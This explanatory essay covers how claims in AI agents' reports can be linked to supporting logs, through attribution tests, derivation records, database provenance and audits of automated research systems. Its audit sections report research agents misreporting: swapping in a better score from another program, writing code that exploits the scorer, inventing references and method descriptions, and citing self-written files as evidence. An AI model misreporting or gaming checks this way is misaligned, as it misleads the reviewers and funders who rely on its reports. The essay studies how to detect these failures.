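# Attributing claims that no single source states: aggregates, absences, causes and conclusions

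## Linking claims to sources, and three claims that no single source states

Claim-level attribution is the practice of linking each statement in a summary or report to the record that supports it, as references do in an encyclopedia article. Over the past five years or so, researchers have tried to do the same for text that language models write, first for answers to questions and lately for the reports of AI agents, systems in which a model runs commands, edits files and works through a long task with little supervision. Attribution is simplest when one passage in the records contains what the claim asserts. But technical reports contain many claims that no single passage states, such as a figure computed over many runs, an assurance that nothing broke, a diagnosis of a fault, or a conclusion that rests on several findings.

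### What an agent leaves behind

A coding agent's main product is a change to a program. Programmers usually look at it as a diff, a listing of the lines added and removed, and store it as a commit, one recorded change to the code base. The work leaves a good deal more behind. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, describe the whole record, which they call a trajectory, as the sequence

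τ = ⟨u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final⟩

Here u₀ is the user's request. Each of the k rounds contains the agent's messages (m), its tool calls (c), such as file reads, edits and test commands, and the resulting observations (o), such as error messages and test output. In the closing message, m_final, the agent summarises what it built and how it checked it. An agent that runs experiments also writes logs and result files of measurements. An artifact is any stored product of the work, such as a code change, log, result file or test report.

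Few people read everything that coding agents produce. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use these agents. Of these, 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the generated code, 56 percent said they inspected diffs, and only 20 percent logged or audited the agent's actions. The respondents came from social media posts, referrals and a paid panel, so they may not represent the profession as a whole. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) explains that review kept pace as long as senior engineers could read code faster than junior ones could write it, but agents write it faster than senior engineers can read it. Osmani once advised people to review every generated line. *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026) no longer gives that advice, but it says a person must still own the decision to ship.

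The gap is wider with research agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine agents worked a combined 800 hours on one safety problem in a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond fabrication* that readers of a research agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files, yet rely on its numbers to decide whether to fund a line of work or publish a result.

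A claim is one checkable statement in a summary or report. A pointer is anything attached to a claim that shows a reader where to check its support, such as a link to a line in a log or a file name with a run number. Attribution means linking a claim to identified sources that support it. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the laborious part of checking an agent's report is working out which passage supports which sentence, and that ordinary logs of an agent's actions help little because they lack those links. There is some evidence that supplying the links helps. In a user study reported in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025), people checked a model's answers faster and more accurately when they could see the supporting sentences.

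### The "According to P, s" test

The standard definition of what it takes for a source to support a claim comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which calls the property "Attributable to Identified Sources", or AIS. The definition starts with standalone propositions, which are declarative sentences that a reader can interpret once the time t is known. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" is a standalone proposition, but "He was 25 years old" is not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is.

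A standalone proposition s at time t is AIS if and only if the system provides, along with s, a set of parts P of some underlying corpus K, and the pair (s, t) is attributable to P. "Attributable" means that a generic hearer will, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s", reading s relative to t.

Most sentences depend on the text before them, so the full definition adds a step. For a sentence s in a context c (the preceding text plus the time), Rashkin and colleagues take its explicature E(c, s), a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions and makes sense without the preceding text. The system must still provide P, s must be interpretable in c, E(c, s) must be a standalone proposition, and the generic hearer must affirm "According to P, E(c, s)". In a conversation about Harrison's first album, for example, the explicature of "he was 25 years old" is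 that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

Suppose P is an encyclopedia passage that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release, November 1968, but not his age. A hearer subtracts 1943 from 1968, sees that Harrison's birthday had already passed by November, and affirms that according to P he was 25. The hearer also has to take "his debut solo album" to mean Harrison's, a step so easy that nobody notices it.

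The other example is closer to what agents report. P gives running times of 178 minutes for *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the whole *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. No source states that total, which is the sum 178 + 179 + 201. The hearer must know from elsewhere that the trilogy consists of exactly these films, and must assume that every running time refers to the theatrical edition, which the evidence specifies only for *The Fellowship of the Ring*. If one of the running times were for an extended cut, the addition would still be correct, but the total would not be the length of the theatrical trilogy.

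Rashkin and colleagues allow arithmetic, since they accept that several parts may jointly justify a proposition through some forms of multi-step reasoning. They do not list the permitted forms, but leave that judgement to a generic hearer, whom they describe as an idealisation. In their own studies, five annotators judged each output, with instructions to apply the test strictly and accept only what they could directly infer from the source. The researchers expect verdicts to vary with background and expertise. Nearly everyone will accept a sum of three numbers, but it is much less clear whether a generic hearer would accept an average over many logs when somebody has discarded a crashed run and P contains only the logs. A pointer for such a figure also needs to include the operation, in what may be called a derivation record.

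A claim can also pass the test and be false. Luo and colleagues describe a case from cattrs, a Python library that turns raw data into typed objects and lets developers register their own conversion functions. While adding a new conversion path, a coding agent wrote that its design preserved this custom behaviour. A reviewing agent then registered a function that always returns an object holding the value 999, ran the new path, and got 1. The new code had bypassed the function, so the coding agent's claim was false. The sentence "According to the agent's message, the new path preserves custom behaviour" is still correct.

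Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out factual truth, and treat the quality of a source as a separate measurement. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, make the same separation for stored records, since a record can be complete, signed and verifiable but describe a wrong answer. They add that a passage may support a sentence that the model produced from memory, so attribution also does not show how an agent arrived at a claim. A claim with a missing source may still be true, but the reader cannot check it.

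### How evaluators score support

Work in this field still centres on two measures from 2023. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had human judges apply the AIS test to search engines that write answers. They define citation recall as the share of statements about the world that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision as the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Precision is needed because an engine that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

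Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both. Let a sentence sᵢ carry a set of cited passages Cᵢ, and let φ(premise, hypothesis) be a language-inference model that returns 1 if the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The sentence has recall 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and

φ(concat(Cᵢ), sᵢ) = 1

where concat joins all the cited passages into one text. A citation c in Cᵢ is irrelevant if φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and φ(concat(Cᵢ \ {c}), sᵢ) = 1, that is, if it cannot support the sentence alone and the remaining citations manage without it. A citation has precision 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The two scores are averages, over sentences for recall and over citations for precision.

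The passages go into the model joined together, so this definition covers the film trilogy. The running times together entail the total (given a model that can add), and removing any one of them breaks the entailment. In practice, though, Gao and colleagues cut their corpus into 100-word passages and allowed at most three citations per sentence, having found that more usually did not help. Three passages are enough for a question about a musician, but not for a statement about thousands of test results.

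Evaluations of research agents in 2026 mostly keep these measures and use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the judge decides whether each sentence of a report needs a citation and, if so, whether the cited sources support it. The paper's own method also looks for the agent that introduced a fault, and sorts faults into four types: content with no support in the agent's input, reliance on input that itself lacked a citation, output without a citation, and citations that cover only part of what the sentence draws on. On 50 sentences from one system, the model judge matched the label the human annotators settled on 76 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, its agreement with those labels was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between the annotators before they settled their differences.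 That is decent agreement for a judge, but the sample is small.

A judge that sees the sources together may accept a claim like the trilogy's running time, while one that sees them one at a time may reject it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) splits a report into pairs of one claim and one cited page, and checks whether the link works, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the facts. The support score is 0 when the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain. If a report cited a separate page for each film, no page would give the total of 558 minutes, so a judge following this rule would fail every pair. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a sentence credit for coverage if the sources cited in it or in neighbouring sentences support everything in it.

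The judges' instructions contain other choices of this kind. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), the judge labels each claim supported, insufficient or contradictory, and "insufficient" covers both an unrelated source and a source that lacks one key piece of evidence. The judge's prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) requires citations for numbers and comparisons but exempts a summary that follows claims already cited. A conclusion drawn from several findings can look exactly like such a summary, and would then be left out of the count. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds no current benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to source passage to source reliability.

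Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that attribution research assumes a small set of passages written for human readers, whereas an agent's working directory may hold thousands of machine-written result entries, many with the same value for different quantities. The main difficulty is then finding the entry that a claim refers to, and a claim may report a real number from the wrong run.

### An invented report

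In an invented example, an AI agent changes a training program's optimizer, the component that adjusts a model's parameters at each step. It then reports: "The change speeds training by 8 percent across runs. No tests regressed. The bug stems from the optimizer change."

The invented report draws on these artifacts. The agent ran five training configurations, each before and after the optimizer change, and kept the logs. The program has 2,400 tests. The bug is a spike in the loss (a measure of the model's error during training) when training resumes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state). Developers and agents have added 64 commits to the code base since the last run without the spike, including the optimizer change.

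"The change speeds training by 8 percent across runs" is an aggregate claim, a claim whose value somebody computes from a set of records. Write bᵢ for the training time of configuration i before the change and aᵢ for the time after it. The claim has the form

8 percent = f({(b₁, a₁), (b₂, a₂), (b₃, a₃), (b₄, a₄), (b₅, a₅)})

for some function f. The invented sentence gives neither f nor the reason for using these five configurations, and a different choice of either can yield a different percentage from the same logs. If one log happened to show a gain of exactly 8 percent, citing it would still be a mistake, since the claim is about the set.

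"No tests regressed" is a negative claim, a claim that something did not happen within some scope. A regression is behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. With T for the suite of 2,400 tests, the sentence amounts to

for every t in T: if t passed before the change, t passes after it.

One regressed test would refute the claim that no tests regressed, but even 2,399 passing tests don't establish it. To affirm "According to these results, no tests regressed," a hearer has to know that the results are complete, which no individual result can show. A test runner may print a final count of zero failures, which the agent can cite. But that count covers only the tests the runner executed, so the hearer still has to know whether it executed all of them.

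"The bug stems from the optimizer change" is a causal claim, a claim that one thing brought about another. On the usual reading it says what would have happened otherwise:

if the code had lacked the optimizer change, and all else had stayed the same, the loss would not have spiked on resuming.

Logs record only what happened. They can show that the code contained the change and that the loss spiked afterwards, but the spike also came after the other 63 commits. An annotator who applies the AIS test strictly to the commit and the loss log should reject the sentence. The invented agent could easily get around this by citing its own earlier message blaming the optimizer, since "According to that message, the bug stems from the optimizer change" would pass the test.

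## What a pointer to several records must contain

A pointer is valid if a reader who follows it can confirm the claim. Often one link is enough, because the claim appears in the linked file. But the invented claim that the optimizer change speeds training by 8 percent across runs needs a pointer to several records, because each log contains the training time of only one run.

Besides naming the ten logs, the pointer must name the calculation that turns their training times into 8 percent, or the reader will have to guess it. With the logs and the calculation, the reader can repeat the arithmetic. The pointer must also give the rule that selected these logs, because the claim is about "runs" in general and the reader can't otherwise tell whether the agent tried eight configurations and left out three that became slower.

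The case for including the output of the calculation is weaker, because a reader who has everything else can compute it, but the output helps locate the error when numbers disagree. Suppose the report says 8 percent and the reader's own calculation gives 7. If the stored output is 7 percent, the agent copied the figure wrongly into its report. If the stored output is 8 percent, the logs or the script have changed, or the stored output never came from them.

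The inputs, the selection rule, the operation and the output make up a derivation record. Write P for the pool of artifacts that the agent could have used, s for the selection rule, X for the inputs, f for the operation and y for the output. The reader, or a program acting for the reader, can then check that

s(P) = X, that f(X) = y, and that y agrees with the figure in the claim.

A claim can fail any one of these checks and pass the other two. The same form fits the invented claim that no tests regressed. X is the test results from before and after the change, s selects every test in the suite, f lists the tests that passed before and fail after, and y is an empty list. The claim that the optimizer change caused the bug fits less well, because no calculation on the existing logs outputs a cause.

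### What fails when a field is missing

For the 8 percent claim, the invented agent's derivation record might look like this:

| Field | Entry in the invented record |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Ten training logs, each with a hash of its contents |
| Selection rule | From the project's folder of runs, the latest completed run of every listed configuration before the change and after it |
| Operation | A script at a named commit, with its settings, that computes the percentage saving for each configuration and averages the five |
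| Output | 8.0 percent, in a result file with its own hash |

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file changes it. The pointer includes hashes because a file can change while keeping its name. Suppose the agent reruns the third configuration overnight and the new log overwrites the old one. The average now comes to 7 percent, and from the name alone the reader can't tell whether the agent miscalculated or the file changed. With a hash, the reader can at least see that this is not the file the agent used.

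Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by automated research systems, and several of the faults they found can be traced to a missing field. One of the systems, Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, searches through many candidate programs, chooses one and writes a paper about it. In one run the chosen program scored 22.79 on the benchmark, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of a different program from a side experiment. A link to the higher figure would have worked, because the figure was in the system's records, but a stated selection rule, such as "the score of the submitted program", would have exposed the switch. The same thing happened in three other papers by this system. One of them reported a score that was too low, so the system was not always picking the best number.

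Another system, AutoResearchClaw, reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scale runs from 0 to 1. It had used its own measure, the sum of the squared lengths of matching text, and presented the result as the benchmark score. The paper was coherent and compared the figure with a baseline computed on the same measure. A reader who knew what operation had produced the score would have spotted the problem at once.

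The code alone may not fully specify the operation. One program by AI Scientist-v2 tuned its own settings only when a certain environment variable was unset. It scored 26.26 during the system's search and 22.34 when the auditors ran it again. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs crashed when the auditors ran them separately, because helper files were missing. The operation field therefore has to cover the environment and every file that the code depends on. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) gives a fuller list for computed results. Besides the code and data versions and a description of the environment, it includes the random seeds and each run's logs, settings, figures and intermediate files. Few systems publish all of this. Of the 24 runnable research systems that *Autonomous Research Agents* examined, 83 percent released code, but only 38 percent released the seeds or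 execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Citing the agent's own file, or every log

An agent could avoid all this by writing "8 percent faster" in a file and citing the file. One record would then state the claim, so the claim would pass the "According to P, s" test.

The trouble is that a record supports a claim only if the record would probably have been different had the claim been false. A training log meets this condition, because a slower run would have left a longer time in it. The agent's file does not, because the agent writes it whenever it makes the claim, true or false. Let H be the hypothesis that training is 8 percent faster, A the agent's assertion of it, and F the existence of the file. Then

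P(F | A, H) = P(F | A, not H), and therefore P(H | A, F) = P(H | A).

A reader who doubted the sentence has just as much reason to doubt it after opening the file. The output in a derivation record is also a file containing the figure, but the reader can delete that file and regenerate it from the logs.

In practice, measurements are hard to tell from agents' statements, because agents write many of their own records. Meng and colleagues built a research system called ScientistOne, in which the agent that develops a solution keeps the experimental log, and a checking program later compares the paper's numbers with that log. A match shows that the numbers agree with the log, but the log itself may be wrong. To test the scores themselves, the audit reran the submitted code on the benchmark's own evaluator. A derivation record should therefore show which program or agent wrote each input, so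 that a reader can tell a timer's reading from an agent's remark.

American courts accept documents prepared to state a claim, but they attach conditions. *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content*, one of the Federal Rules of Evidence, lets a court admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The records must themselves be admissible, and the party offering the summary must make the originals or duplicates available for the other parties to examine or copy. Under Rule 803(10), whose text appears in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party can use testimony or a certificate that a diligent search failed to find a public record to prove that the record does not exist. The same evidence can be used to prove that an event did not happen, but only if a public office regularly kept records of events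 of that kind. Before accepting the claim "no tests regressed", a software project could likewise require that somebody searched diligently and that a failure would have left a record. Both rules govern what a court may admit as evidence, so the other side can still argue that the summary or the search was wrong.

The opposite way to cheat is to cite every log in the project. This pointer includes the ten relevant logs, but it would fit every other claim in the report too, and would fit "3 percent faster" as well as "8 percent faster". The reader still has to find the ten logs and figure out the calculation, which is the work a pointer is supposed to save.

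### Where-, why- and how-provenance

Database researchers have a precise version of this problem. A database query takes rows from stored tables and produces new rows, and a user may want to know where a result came from. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, distinguish three kinds of answer, using the database of an online travel portal. Five of its rows are enough to show the difference:

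| Row | Stored in | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| t₁ | Agencies | BayTours, San Francisco, phone 415-1200 |
| t₂ | Agencies | HarborCruz, Santa Cruz, phone 831-3000 |
| t₅ | Tours | BayTours, to Santa Cruz, boat, $250 |
| t₆ | Tours | BayTours, to Monterey, boat, $400 |
| t₇ | Tours | HarborCruz, to Monterey, boat, $200 |

A query returns the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. One row of the result is "BayTours, 415-1200".

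Where-provenance identifies the cell from which the query copied a value. For the phone number, that is the phone cell of t₁. An ordinary citation similarly points the reader to the place where the statement appears.

Why-provenance identifies sets of input rows that suffice to produce the result. Cheney and colleagues call such a set a witness. The BayTours row has the witnesses {t₁, t₅} and {t₁, t₆}, because the query requires the agency's row and either one of its two boat tours.

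How-provenance also shows how the rows combine, as a polynomial. Here it is t₁·t₅ + t₁·t₆, where multiplication means that the query used the rows together and addition separates alternative derivations. The polynomial can include details that the witnesses omit. For example, a different query on the same database gives a row the polynomial t₁² + t₁·t₃ (t₃ is another BayTours tour). The t₁² term shows that one derivation uses t₁ twice, while the corresponding witness is just {t₁}.

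For a query Q on a database I, the set of all witnesses for a result row t is

Wit(Q, I, t) = {J ⊆ I | t ∈ Q(J)}.

The whole database I satisfies this definition, so a pointer to everything counts as support. The usual remedy is to require a minimal witness, one that contains no smaller witness. For the BayTours row, {t₁, t₅} is minimal and {t₁, t₅, t₆} is not.

Minimal witnesses work for queries like this one, in which adding rows to the database never removes a row from the result, but they don't work for averages. The average price of a boat tour to Monterey is $300, a figure that no cell contains and that comes from t₆ and t₇ together. If the portal added a third boat tour to Monterey at $300, the average would still be $300, and by the definition above the new row alone would be a minimal witness for it. An older notion, lineage, is the better model here because it collects all the rows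 that contributed. A pointer for an average must include every record the selection rule picks out, even if a smaller set happens to give the same number.

*Proof-of-Retention* (2026), which deals with data shared between organisations, uses a stricter test than Cheney and colleagues do. A witness is valid only if rerunning the operation on it alone reproduces the whole result exactly, which is the check f(X) = y from the derivation record.

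Database researchers always have the query, which contains both the selection rule ("type is boat") and the operation. A sentence in an agent's report comes without a query, so the derivation record has to supply one.

### A shared vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for such records. *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which helps others judge its quality or reliability. An entity is a thing such as a file. An activity uses entities and generates new ones. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, bears some responsibility for the activity.

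W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects that a newspaper's chart of crime figures is wrong. The provenance shows that an activity, compose1, used a government data set and a list of regions to generate the aggregated data behind the chart, so the blogger can look for the error at each step. PROV treats every revision of a document as a new entity, so a record can refer to a fixed version.

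In PROV's terms, the invented logs are entities, the calculation is an activity, and the 8 percent figure is an entity that the activity generated. PROV can also record the script as the plan that the activity followed, but the plan is optional. A correct PROV record could therefore show that some calculation used ten logs and produced 8 percent without giving the calculation or the reason for choosing those logs.

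### data-to-paper

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, an early system that linked computed numbers to their origins. The system, built at the Technion in Israel, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to turn a data set into a research paper in about an hour. The models wrote the analysis code and the text, while ordinary software around them tracked the numbers.

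When the analysis code runs, the software starts recording which lines of code produce each output file and which file each table in the paper comes from. Before the model writes the results section, the software attaches a unique label to every number the model will see and instructs the model to wrap each number it writes in a link to the matching label. For a number that the code never produced, such as an odds ratio converted from a regression coefficient, the model must write a formula over the labelled values and add a short explanation. The software computes the formula's value and puts the formula in an appendix of notes. A rule-based check then confirms that every number has a link and that the link leads to the right label. If the model writes "[unknown]" in place of a missing value, the software aborts the run.

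A reader can then click from a number in the text to the note with its formula, then to the table, the output file, and the lines of code that wrote the file. For a number with a formula, these links are nearly a full derivation record. The selection rule has no field of its own, but a reader who knows the programming language can find it in the analysis code.

Ifargan and colleagues also checked many of the system's papers by hand. Of ten papers in which the system chose its own research question, eight had a correct analysis and two had fundamental errors. On a more complex task, the error rate was 90 percent, but it fell to between 10 and 20 percent when the researchers asked the system to compare fewer models. Most of these papers predate the links, so the rates do not measure how well the links work. However, links to numbers would not prevent some of the errors. In ten attempts to repeat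 a published study of newborn care, every paper reproduced the analysis correctly, but two misinterpreted the results.

### ScientistOne and its audit

Two years later, Meng and colleagues at Google extended the idea from numbers to other kinds of claim. Their rule, Chain-of-Evidence, requires every claim in a research paper to trace back through recorded steps to a source. It covers four types of claim, each with its own chain. They built a system, ScientistOne, to follow the rule. The audit tests finished papers, whoever wrote them.

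ScientistOne reads up to 100 papers on the topic, then has several agents develop and test solutions in parallel and picks the best. To write the paper, a model drafts an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag, such as a line number in the experimental log or the key of a reference. A program checks that each tagged item exists and that the main score matches the best run. A second model call looks for contradictions, unfair comparisons and overclaims, and a third rewrites the outline to fix the problems these checks found. The system writes the full text only after the outline has been revised.

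The text goes through a claim verifier, because rewriting can distort a claim that was correct in the outline. The verifier applies a different rule to each type:

| Claim type | Chain the standard requires | Claim verifier | Audit of finished papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | The cited work exists and its content fits the description | Looks up the reference, then a model judges whether the abstract supports the claim | Looks up the reference |
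| Numerical | The value traces to a recorded output | Compares the value with the cited log line, side experiment or baseline | Reruns the code and compares the main score |
| Methodological | The description matches the code | Compares the wording with the cited part of the log | Models compare the method section with the code |
| Conclusion | The claim follows from supported claims by verifiable reasoning | No rule | No check |

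The system removes claims it cannot support. It also strips all tags from the final text, so readers of the finished paper can't see the links the verifier used.

The audit also checks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the program that scores it. Meng and colleagues ran each of five systems three times on each of five computer-systems problems, which gave 75 papers. They left one problem out of the score check because its scores depend on the hardware.

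| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers with rule-breaking code | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

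ScientistOne did best or joint best on every check. The largest differences are in references and methods, where a system's design matters a great deal. DeepScientist had tools for looking up references and instructions to use them, but it never used them and wrote its bibliographies from the model's memory. In AutoResearchClaw, the agent that wrote the paper could not see the logic of the code, so it made up algorithm names and descriptions.

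The results call for caution because Meng and colleagues designed the standard, the winning system and the audit. They also had to adapt the other four systems to tasks those systems were not made for, and they attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's rule-breaking to that mismatch. People reviewed the faults that the first three checks flagged, but nobody searched systematically for faults that the checks missed. At least one missed fault favoured ScientistOne. One of its programs contained a known trick for inflating the score, and only one of the five model judges flagged it.

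Within ScientistOne's own 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them, or 98 percent, to the log line cited in their tag. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as "80GB GPU" read as a result. But the verifier only checks whether a number within 5 percent of the claimed one appears near the cited line. The published rules contain no step that computes a figure from several lines. The invented 8 percent would pass only if some record already contained a number close to it, so agents have an incentive to write their conclusions into the log.

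The system checks conclusions much less thoroughly than the other types. The model call that looks for overclaims applies to them, but it works on the outline, before the system writes the full text, and it relies on one model's judgment. The verifier has no rule for conclusions, the audit has no check for them, and Meng and colleagues list checking them as an open problem. A program could check their example, "outperforms baseline by 5%", by subtracting one score from another, so even the easiest conclusions have no check of their own.

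The gap seems to affect quality. An automated reviewer gave three ScientistOne papers on the same problem overall scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. According to Meng and colleagues, the rejected papers used exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal", which the verifier did not fully catch, while accepted papers made measured claims from the same data.

### Claims as entries in an event log

In August 2026, Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States proposed a format that would keep the links ScientistOne discards (*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*). They start from the logs that agents already produce, which list every call to a model or tool. These logs show what happened at a given time, but not which measurement is supposed to support a given sentence in the paper.

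In the proposed format, a system writes to an append-only log. Every draft, data set, program, result and claim gets its own entry with an identifier. Other entries record the operations that made one item from others, checkers' verdicts, decisions to keep or discard an item, and human interventions. A claim's entry lists its evidence and can include what Yin and colleagues call an evidence binding, which gives the exact place in the evidence, the value found there or the rule applied to it, and its role in supporting the claim.

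In their worked example, an agent writes that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when the experiment showed less. The trace begins with entries for the experiment log and the draft paper. An operation then extracts the claim from the draft, and the claim gets its own entry, bound to a row of measurements in the experiment log. A numerical checker compares the claim with the measurements and adds the verdict "unsupported", along with the claimed value and the value it found. A reviewer can search for all unsupported claims and find this one without reading thousands of model calls. If the agent corrects the sentence, the old claim and its verdict stay in the trace.

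The example also shows why Yin and colleagues insist on separating derivation from support. The claim derives from the draft, because the system found it there, but only the experiment log could support it. A format with a single kind of link would link the claim to both in the same way, and a careless reader might take the draft as evidence, accidentally repeating the problem with the self-written file.

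The format depends on five rules. Every reference must lead to an earlier entry or be marked as an outside import. No version of an item may descend from itself. Every final scientific claim must have an evidence binding, a failed check or an explicit "unsupported" label. Every verdict must identify the item checked and the version of the checker. Finally, when private data is hidden, the record must still show that an entry existed, so that readers can tell private evidence from missing evidence.

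The format can hold every field of a derivation record. The invented agent could enter the average as an operation with ten logs as its parents and the 8 percent result as its child, and bind the claim to that result. The log would also include any decision to discard a run and the rule behind it, so a reader could look for the three slow configurations. However, the list of minimum fields accepts either a reference to a file or a hash, and only the hash would reveal a later edit. Each discipline would also have to decide which items deserve an entry, and if failed runs don't get one, readers still couldn't see that the average leaves them out.

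Yin and colleagues have not yet tested the format. They suggest asking independent auditors to recover the evidence for each claim from a trace. They also suggest testing whether reviewers with traces find unsupported claims faster than reviewers with only the best existing records.

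## Aggregate claims: one figure computed from many runs

Suppose the ten logs behind the invented report contain these training times, in hours:

| Configuration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| After the change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 52 | 92 |

Total training time fell 8 percent, from 100 hours to 92, but only because the fifth configuration got faster. The other four took exactly as long as before. Whether the optimizer change "speeds training by 8 percent across runs" depends on how the agent combines the ten times.

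### Four results from the same logs

As before, bᵢ is the time of configuration i before the change and aᵢ the time after it.

| Operation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − Σaᵢ / Σbᵢ | 8.0 percent | Share of all training hours saved |
| Σbᵢ / Σaᵢ − 1 | 8.7 percent | Extra training done per hour |
| Mean of 1 − aᵢ/bᵢ | 2.7 percent | Average saving, with every configuration counting equally |
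| Median of 1 − aᵢ/bᵢ | 0 percent | Saving of the middle configuration |

The 8.0 and the 2.7 are both averages of the same five percentages (four zeros and 13.3), with different weights. The reduction in total time weights each configuration by its share of the original hours:

1 − Σaᵢ / Σbᵢ = Σ wᵢ (1 − aᵢ/bᵢ), where wᵢ = bᵢ / Σbⱼ.

The fifth configuration took 60 of the 100 hours, so its weight is 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 13.3 = 8. The plain mean gives it a weight of only 0.2, and 0.2 × 13.3 = 2.7. The 8.7 comes from reading "speeds" literally, as work per hour. It is close to 8.0 only because the change is small. If training time halved, the time saved would be 50 percent, but the increase in work per hour would be 100 percent.

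All of these formulas are valid. A laboratory that pays for machine time cares about the total, at least if its future jobs resemble these five. A developer about to start a 10-hour job should expect to save no time. Many readers will probably take "across runs" to mean that a typical run got faster, and the median shows that it didn't.

The pointer therefore has to specify the formula. The derivation record sketched earlier averages the five percentage savings, which gives 2.7 with these logs, so the record would fail the check against the claim. An agent that meant the total has to name it in the record, and preferably in the sentence too.

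### A token for every record

A reader who has the formula may still want to know how much the result depends on any one log. Database theory has a compact way to store the answer. The polynomials that Cheney and colleagues describe show which rows combine to produce a row of the result, but Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) proved in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* that these polynomials can't represent a maximum, a sum or an average.

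Their argument for the maximum uses a table of two rows, with values 10 and 20 and tokens x and y. A token is 1 if its row is present and 0 if it is absent. With both rows present, the maximum is 20, so the annotation on the answer "10" must be zero. Deleting the second row makes the maximum 10, so the same annotation must then be non-zero. But the annotations are polynomials that use only addition and multiplication, with no negative coefficients, so lowering y from 1 to 0 can never raise their value, and no annotation can meet both requirements.

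One way out is to list the result for every possible set of surviving rows. For five records that means 32 cases, but for 50 it means more than a thousand trillion. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead attach tokens to the values inside the result. The sum of three salaries, 20, 10 and 30, becomes

r₁⊗20 + r₂⊗10 + r₃⊗30.

The symbol ⊗ pairs a value with its token and postpones the multiplication until the token has a number. If r₁ = 1, r₂ = 0 and r₃ = 2, then the first record occurs once, the second is deleted, the third occurs twice, and the sum is 80. If r₁ is also 0, the sum is 60. The expression grows only in proportion to the number of records, and deleting a record from it gives the same result as deleting that record from the data and rerunning the query. An average needs two expressions, one for the sum and one for the count.

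The invented 8 percent also needs two, one for the hours before the change and one for the hours after:

B = r₁⊗10 + r₂⊗10 + r₃⊗10 + r₄⊗10 + r₅⊗60

A = r₁⊗10 + r₂⊗10 + r₃⊗10 + r₄⊗10 + r₅⊗52

Once the tokens have numbers, the reduction is 1 − A/B.

| Tokens | Hours before | Hours after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All set to 1 | 100 | 92 | 8.0 percent |
| r₁ = 0 (no first configuration) | 90 | 82 | 8.9 percent |
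| r₅ = 0 (no fifth configuration) | 40 | 40 | 0 percent |
| r₅ = 2 (fifth configuration counted twice) | 160 | 144 | 10.0 percent |

Removing any one of the four short configurations barely changes the figure, but removing the fifth eliminates the saving. This doesn't make the claim wrong, since big jobs often dominate a total and the 8 hours are a real saving, but the reader now knows which log to check first. The last row shows that the percentage also depends on the mix of jobs, and a project with more long runs would save more.

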